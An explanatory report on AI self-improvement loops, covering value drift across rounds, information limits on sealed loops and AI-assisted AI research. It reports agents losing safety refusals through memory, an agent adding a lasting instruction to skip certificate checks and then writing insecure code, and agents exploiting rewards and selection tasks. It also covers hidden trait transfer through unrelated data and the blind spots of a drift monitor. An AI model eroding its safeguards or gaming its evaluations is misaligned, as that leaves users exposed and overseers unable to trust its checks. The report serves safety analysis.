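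Iterated amplification works only if, in each round, the person and the copies together are still trying to do what people want, and so is the model that learns from them. AlphaGo Zero did not need this because the rules of Go determined the winner of every game. If a network began to favor capturing stones over winning, training on its losses would correct it. Iterated amplification is meant for questions that have no such final result.

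Even a small risk per round becomes serious in a long loop. If each round has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the model's aims, the aims have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, the risk per round would have to be about one in 100,000.

This calculation assumes that nothing repairs the damage. Suppose instead that in each round an outside check removes 10% of the accumulated drift, and then the round adds one unit. The total settles at 10 units, a stable crossing like those described earlier. The check needs a fixed reference outside the loop. If it compared the model only with the previous version, the difference would be small every time, even while the total kept growing.

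Pope describes how a slight bias could grow. If a model biased against some group removes "implausible" texts from the next model's training data, it may remove too many favourable texts about that group. The next model would then be more biased and would filter the texts in turn. Pope gives an argument without measurements, but the mechanism is the same as for the exploit that spread through imperfect tests in an earlier section.

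### Measured changes in conduct

The clearest measurements concern refusals of harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Models trained with Absolute Zero became less safe, although that loop contains only harmless programming problems.

One coding agent that stored its past experience in memory went from refusing 99.4% of harmful programming requests to refusing 54.4%. The underlying model's weights did not change, so restoring or protecting them would not have helped.

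*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety, so when self-training makes a model less safe, the self-generated data may not be the cause. To find out what the loop adds, researchers would need to train the same model on ordinary outside data for the same length of time and compare the results.

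Pu and colleagues also describe unsafe behavior that persisted after its cause was removed. Researchers gave Hyperagents, which can edit its own improvement procedure, benchmark tasks that involved websites with unverified security certificates. The system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The instruction presumably survived selection because skipping the checks did not lower the benchmark score.

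Traits can also spread through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Number sequences from a model that had learned harmful behaviour also made a second model give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

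The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different families. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a proof about models that start from the same weights. If one model has changed slightly and the other takes a small training step towards its outputs, on any inputs, that step can't move the second model's weights away from the first's. The outputs apparently contain information about the weights that produced them, which a model that started from different weights can't pick up.

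Self-improvement loops often meet this condition. In STaR and ReST-EM, a fine-tuned version of the original model writes the solutions, and the original model then trains on them. If the fine-tuned version has picked up an unwanted trait, checking the answers won't necessarily remove it, because correct solutions can still pass it on. Nobody has shown that this effect builds up over many rounds, but inspecting the training data may not be enough to rule out a change in values.

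### SAHOO's drift monitor

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring drift and stopping a run when it becomes too large. Its Goal Drift Index compares a model's current response with its first one, combining changes in meaning (weighted 0.38), overall output patterns (0.29), format (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). A run stops if the index passes a threshold of about 0.44, if the response breaks every rule set for it, or if quality seems likely to fall.

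They tested this on 189 tasks with Qwen3-8B, for up to 20 cycles per task.

| Type of task | Quality before | Quality after | Relative gain | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 |

The percentages are relative, so the programming gain is 12.3 points on a 100-point scale. The programming and mathematics runs had no rule violations. The truthfulness runs had 170, and more than half were fabrications.

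In each of these cycles, the model receives a prompt with feedback on its last response and writes a new response. Sahoo and colleagues call the result an improved model, but they report no update to its weights. The cycles are therefore not rounds of a self-improvement loop as defined here, and the experiment provides no evidence about forgetting or about values that change through training. The feedback also draws on scores calculated from reference solutions, so some of the gain may come from outside information about the right answer.

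The experiment also does not show that monitoring reduced drift, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same cycles without the monitor. They call the comparison "implicit" and write that unmonitored runs would probably have drifted more. The low drift scores are weak evidence for this, because the system stops any run that passes the threshold. The paper also gives two figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of runs that settled down before the limit of 20 cycles. Both refer to the same 173 of 189 tasks, and only 91.5% is arithmetically correct.

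The index measures how much a model's responses change, not whether the change is harmful. It would give a high drift score to a model that replaces a wrong answer with a very different correct one, and a low score to a model that makes a correct answer wrong by changing a single digit. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first model already has the wrong values, the index measures only how far later responses move from those values.

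## Whether a sealed loop could improve without limit

A sealed loop receives no new data, measurement or correction once it has started. AlphaZero became superhuman from little more than the rules of a game, yet people often object that a sealed loop can't keep improving because a model can't create new information by processing its own output. A theorem in information theory seems to support this objection.

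### What the data-processing inequality rules out

Let M be an unknown fact about the world, D the data a model has about it, and Y anything the model works out from D. Since Y depends on M only through D,

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D).

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality.

Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, and the only evidence is a report that is right 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether the drug works. If one model summarises the report and reverses its verdict 10% of the time, a second model that sees only the summary has about 0.32 bits. A perfect summary would preserve all 0.53 bits, but rereading the report could not add more.

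Go is different because its rules determine the result of perfect play from every position. Anyone who knows the rules could work out that result with enough computation and no further information.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate this with a list of n positions, one of which holds a 1 while the rest hold 0. The list fixes where the 1 is, but a learner with time to inspect only b positions gains, on average,

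log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

bits about its location. With 1,024 positions, that is 0.01 bits after one inspection, 5.5 after 512 and 10 after 1,023. The list stays the same throughout. The inequality therefore puts a ceiling on what any method can learn from given data, but it doesn't show how close a particular method will get.

### Epiplexity

Standard information theory can't describe what AlphaZero gained by training, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the trained network from AlphaZero's code and the rules of chess, so the network would contain almost nothing new for it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

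To define it, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data sets within a time limit T. For data X, the best program is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to this learner.

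Suppose the data is 10,000 bits long and there are four candidate programs.

| Program | Length | Bits still needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as random | 20 | 10,000 | 10,020 |
| Uses the main patterns | 500 | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| Uses many finer patterns | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Simulates the source exactly, but slowly | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the time limit rules out the exact simulation, the second program is best and the epiplexity is 500 bits. If there is enough time to run the simulation, the epiplexity falls to 100 bits. A learner with less computing power can therefore have more to learn from the same data, because it has to use patterns in place of calculations it can't run.

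Finzi and colleagues tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. Under another, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from random noise. Under a third, they kept improving as they used more computation, and the epiplexity was high. The three rules are almost equally simple, so running a simple program can produce either a lot to learn or only noise.

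In a second experiment with the third rule, models that predicted the final row directly learned more structure as their computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, models that worked through the calculation in 16 stages suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply. The 16-stage models had probably learned the short rule itself, as in the last row of the table.

Chess resembles the third rule. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by searching every line, given an astronomical amount of time. AlphaZero had far less time, and its network has tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation produced the information in the network. They support this by analogy for AlphaZero, but with measurements for the automata.

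This answers the objection that a sealed loop can't learn anything, but it doesn't show that one could learn forever. In chess, no player can improve beyond perfect play. More generally, Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that epiplexity can grow without limit as data sets get longer. But they guarantee only logarithmic growth, which means a fixed amount for each doubling of the data's length. Epiplexity also measures how much structure the data has, whether or not that structure is useful.

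### What gives a loop its direction

A loop also needs something to make it change for the better. Let Q be a model's distribution of answers and R its successor's. If the successor trains only to reproduce the old model's answers, its average loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖R),

where H is entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The successor can't change H(Q), and the divergence is zero only when R equals Q. For example, if the old model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, a successor that does the same has a loss of 0.88 bits. One that answers "yes" 80% of the time has a loss of 0.92, even if "yes" is correct. Zenil and colleagues therefore call pure self-imitation an identity operation, because the ideal result is the same model again.

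They also calculate how much outside correction would remove a model's initial error. In each round, they mix a share α_t of a fixed outside distribution P into the model:

Q_(t+1) = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t.

If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, and the error approaches zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The outside share can therefore shrink toward zero and the model will still approach P, as long as the shares add up to infinity. But a fixed set of outside examples can't take the model beyond P.

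Rules can, because they also apply to attempts that nobody has made before. Zenil and colleagues count rules, proof checkers and experiments as outside correction, so they don't consider self-play in chess closed in the relevant sense. Schaul's *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) puts the proof checker inside the closed system. Both want a standard that the model can't alter, so their disagreement is partly about where to draw the boundary. A loop with an exact checker installed at the start is still sealed as defined here.

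Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability under three conditions. Its feedback must be informative and stay aligned with what an outside observer wants, its experience must be broad enough, and it must have enough capacity. The observer can measure the agent's performance but can't send anything back.

His example is a search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The system contains an agent, Lean, a list of theorems and conjectures, and a second list for lemmas, the smaller results used to prove larger ones. The agent gets a point for each new verified proof of a statement on the first list. It might learn to break theorems into reusable lemmas and prove more and more of the list, until it eventually proves the hypothesis.

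The weakness of this argument is that most of the difficulty lies in meeting its conditions. If feedback stays aligned forever and experience covers everything that matters, we should expect the agent to improve. Schaul acknowledges that using Lean avoids most of the feedback problem. He also writes that no current way of training language models provides good enough feedback for the general case. Predicting the next token can't take a model beyond its data, asking people for their preferences means the loop is no longer sealed, and a model can learn to exploit a reward model trained on those preferences.

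As a remedy, he proposes having agents play many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for everything. A further judge then decides which games are worth playing. It can decide after seeing the results, which is easier than judging every answer.

However, this judge needs a measure of good results. Schaul suggests that a validation set of tasks could guide the choice of games. In a sealed loop, nobody could replace that set once the agent began to exploit it. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed a mild version of this problem, improving more on the 50 tasks used to select its agents than on the full test.

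### Computation in place of data

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, distinguishes two sources of self-improvement. A loop can use computation to draw out what a model already knows implicitly, or it can acquire new data. In Go, computation does both, because everything there is to know about the game is in its tree of possible games, and a program that explores more of the tree is also collecting data. A language model that trains on its own long chains of reasoning learns to reach the same conclusions faster, but it learns no new facts about the outside world. Gwern therefore expects this kind of gain to run out.

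Such a limit could still be very high. A model that knows a million facts could compare about 500 billion pairs of them. Even if nearly all the pairs were useless, a few might lead to discoveries, provided the model had a way to recognise them.

Gwern also suggests letting a little outside information into the loop. A model would explore the consequences of its beliefs at length, find the uncertain claim that affects the most other conclusions, and ask a person about it. This would make good use of the little information it receives.

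David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want to let much more into the loop from outside. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, using rewards based on measurements such as a person's health or exam results. A model that learns only from human thought can inherit human mistakes. A model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed to make predictions and test them to overturn that explanation.

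Experience has drawbacks too. An agent can learn to manipulate a measurement, just as it can exploit any other reward. The world is also much slower than a board game. If each round depended on a two-year medical trial, a loop would complete 50 rounds in a century, whereas AlphaZero's chess run made 700,000 updates in nine hours. Running many trials at once would provide more data per round but would not shorten the rounds.

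### Whether language models could invent concepts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a closed system of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. He imagines training a model on text without linear algebra or anything based on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model would fail at difficult problems that go beyond the textbooks.

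He reasons that a language model passes its text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Eigenvectors make sense only to someone who understands matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. The model would have to build this chain of ideas within its fixed number of layers, then do it again for the next token. A human student can spend weeks on the early ideas, and the resulting changes in her brain make the later ones easier to understand.

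Critics reply that a model can write notes to itself. Each pass through the layers adds only one token, but over many passes the model can build up an explanation that it reads in later passes. Training could also teach it to write explanations that it can absorb quickly. Byrnes answers that such notes only give the model more textbook material to read. Nobody has run the experiment, so both positions are still predictions.

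The argument about layers applies to models with frozen weights. A self-improvement loop updates the model's weights, so the model could in principle learn one concept in each round and build on it in the next. Byrnes treats his doubt about such loops as a separate claim. The evidence from earlier sections is mixed. Many loops mainly make a model's existing methods more reliable, but STaR's model learned to add longer numbers than any it had trained on. This extended a familiar method rather than introducing a new concept.

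Others have pointed to language models that use Lean to make progress in a way that resembles human mathematics. Byrnes objects that people did mathematics long before proof assistants existed. In *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse*, he attributes this to a general human ability to judge whether ideas fit together in any subject. He expects some future advance to give AI systems open-ended learning in every field, including mathematics without proof assistants. His doubts about language models therefore don't extend to every possible sealed loop.

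Human judgement in mathematics works, but it is fallible. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error. Heawood caught it because he checked the work independently, whereas copies of one model might all miss the same error.

### A century in a box: mathematics

Suppose someone shuts a group of language models in a box for a century, with a powerful computer and everything published so far. The models can run programs and retrain themselves, but nothing else enters the box.

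In mathematics, they would have a good source of feedback. Even if nobody gave them Lean, they could write a proof checker, since the rules of logic are in the published literature. They would also never run out of theorems to prove, so mathematics has no equivalent of perfect play in chess.

The models still couldn't prove some truths. Finzi and colleagues describe a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the shortest program that can produce a given string of digits. For any fixed set of axioms, there is a length L such that no proof from those axioms can show that a particular string needs a program longer than L, even though nearly all long strings do. The models could add new axioms, but they couldn't use a proof checker to decide which ones to accept.

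Computation would be a more immediate limit. Suppose there are ten plausible choices at each step of a proof and the computer can check a billion complete proofs per second. In a century, it could check about 3 × 10^18 proofs, enough to try every proof of 18 steps but not every proof of 19. A computer a thousand times faster would reach only 21 steps. A lemma that replaced ten steps with one would help much more, because it would shorten a 27-step proof to 18 steps.

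The models' progress would therefore depend heavily on inventing good lemmas and concepts, which Byrnes doubts they could do. Self-Guided Self-Play provides some evidence that they could, since the statements it invented helped it prove new theorems for 200 rounds. But people chose its targets and wrote the instructions that kept the statements relevant. In the box, the models would have to notice for themselves if they had spent ten years on correct but worthless theorems.

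Of the positions above, Schaul's fits this case best. Feedback on proofs would be exact, and the models could use it as long as the computer ran. Computation would also substitute for data, as Gwern describes for Go. Zenil's objection to self-imitation would not apply, because the checker could reject the models' proofs. Silver and Sutton could accept the result too, since they treat AlphaProof's practice with Lean as a form of experience.

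Even so, the models couldn't improve without limit on a fixed computer. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of possible states, so the models must be at their best in one of them. Schaul sets this problem aside by assuming that computing power and memory keep growing, and a proof of unlimited improvement would need a growing computer. On a fixed computer, the limit might still be so high that the models would not come close to it in a century.

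### A century in a box: biology

The models could make some progress in biology as well. They could reanalyse published experiments, connect results from separate fields and find errors in the literature. Zenil and colleagues distinguish progress that uses computation to get more out of existing evidence from progress that adds evidence. Models in the box could make only the first kind.

Suppose two explanations of a disease are initially equally likely and predict every published result equally well. Even a century of calculation can't justify preferring one to the other. If the models all settled on one, that would reflect their shared biases, much as a majority vote can settle on a wrong answer. A single experiment that identifies the correct explanation 90% of the time would change the odds from even to nine to one.

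The models might run simulations instead of experiments, since living things obey physical laws that are already largely known. Finzi and colleagues consider a similar idea for natural data in general and conclude that the computation would probably be beyond any physically possible observer. A simulation also needs the right starting conditions. The laws of physics alone don't determine which genes an unstudied species has, and the models would have no data on a virus that evolved after the box closed.

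Schaul's first condition fails here, because nothing inside the sealed loop could keep feedback aligned with facts that the data contains no evidence of. Better judgement of the kind Byrnes describes would help the models reject confused theories, but human biologists have that judgement and still need laboratories. Silver and Sutton's argument is much stronger in biology than in mathematics.

The century could still be useful to whoever opened the box, because the models could have worked out which experiments would settle the most questions. A few months of laboratory work, which would be Gwern's small opening used once at the end, might then achieve far more than usual.

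### When laboratories use models to build their successors

AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and help train new models. Zenil and colleagues trace the idea behind this to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested that a machine able to design better machines could start a self-reinforcing process. Good's idea requires each model to be better than the last and to make the process of improvement more effective.

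In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate shares a weakness with loops in which a model judges its own work.

The share of the work that models do is also different from the increase in speed. If tasks that once took 26% of a project's time now took none, and everything else took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast, because 74% of the time would remain. The actual speedup could be smaller if people had to spend time checking the results, or larger if the models also helped with the other tasks.

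Suppose each improvement speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement r times as large. Starting from a gain of 1, the total never exceeds 2 if r is 0.5, or 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the feedback sustains itself and the total has no limit. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback in AI research was not yet self-sustaining, which means that r was still below 1.

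Even if r rose above 1, this would not show that a sealed loop could do the same, because AI laboratories keep adding new chips, data and their researchers' judgement, and learn from how people use their products. As models make ideas easier to produce, these outside contributions could become more important. Zenil and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing changes to finding out which ones work.
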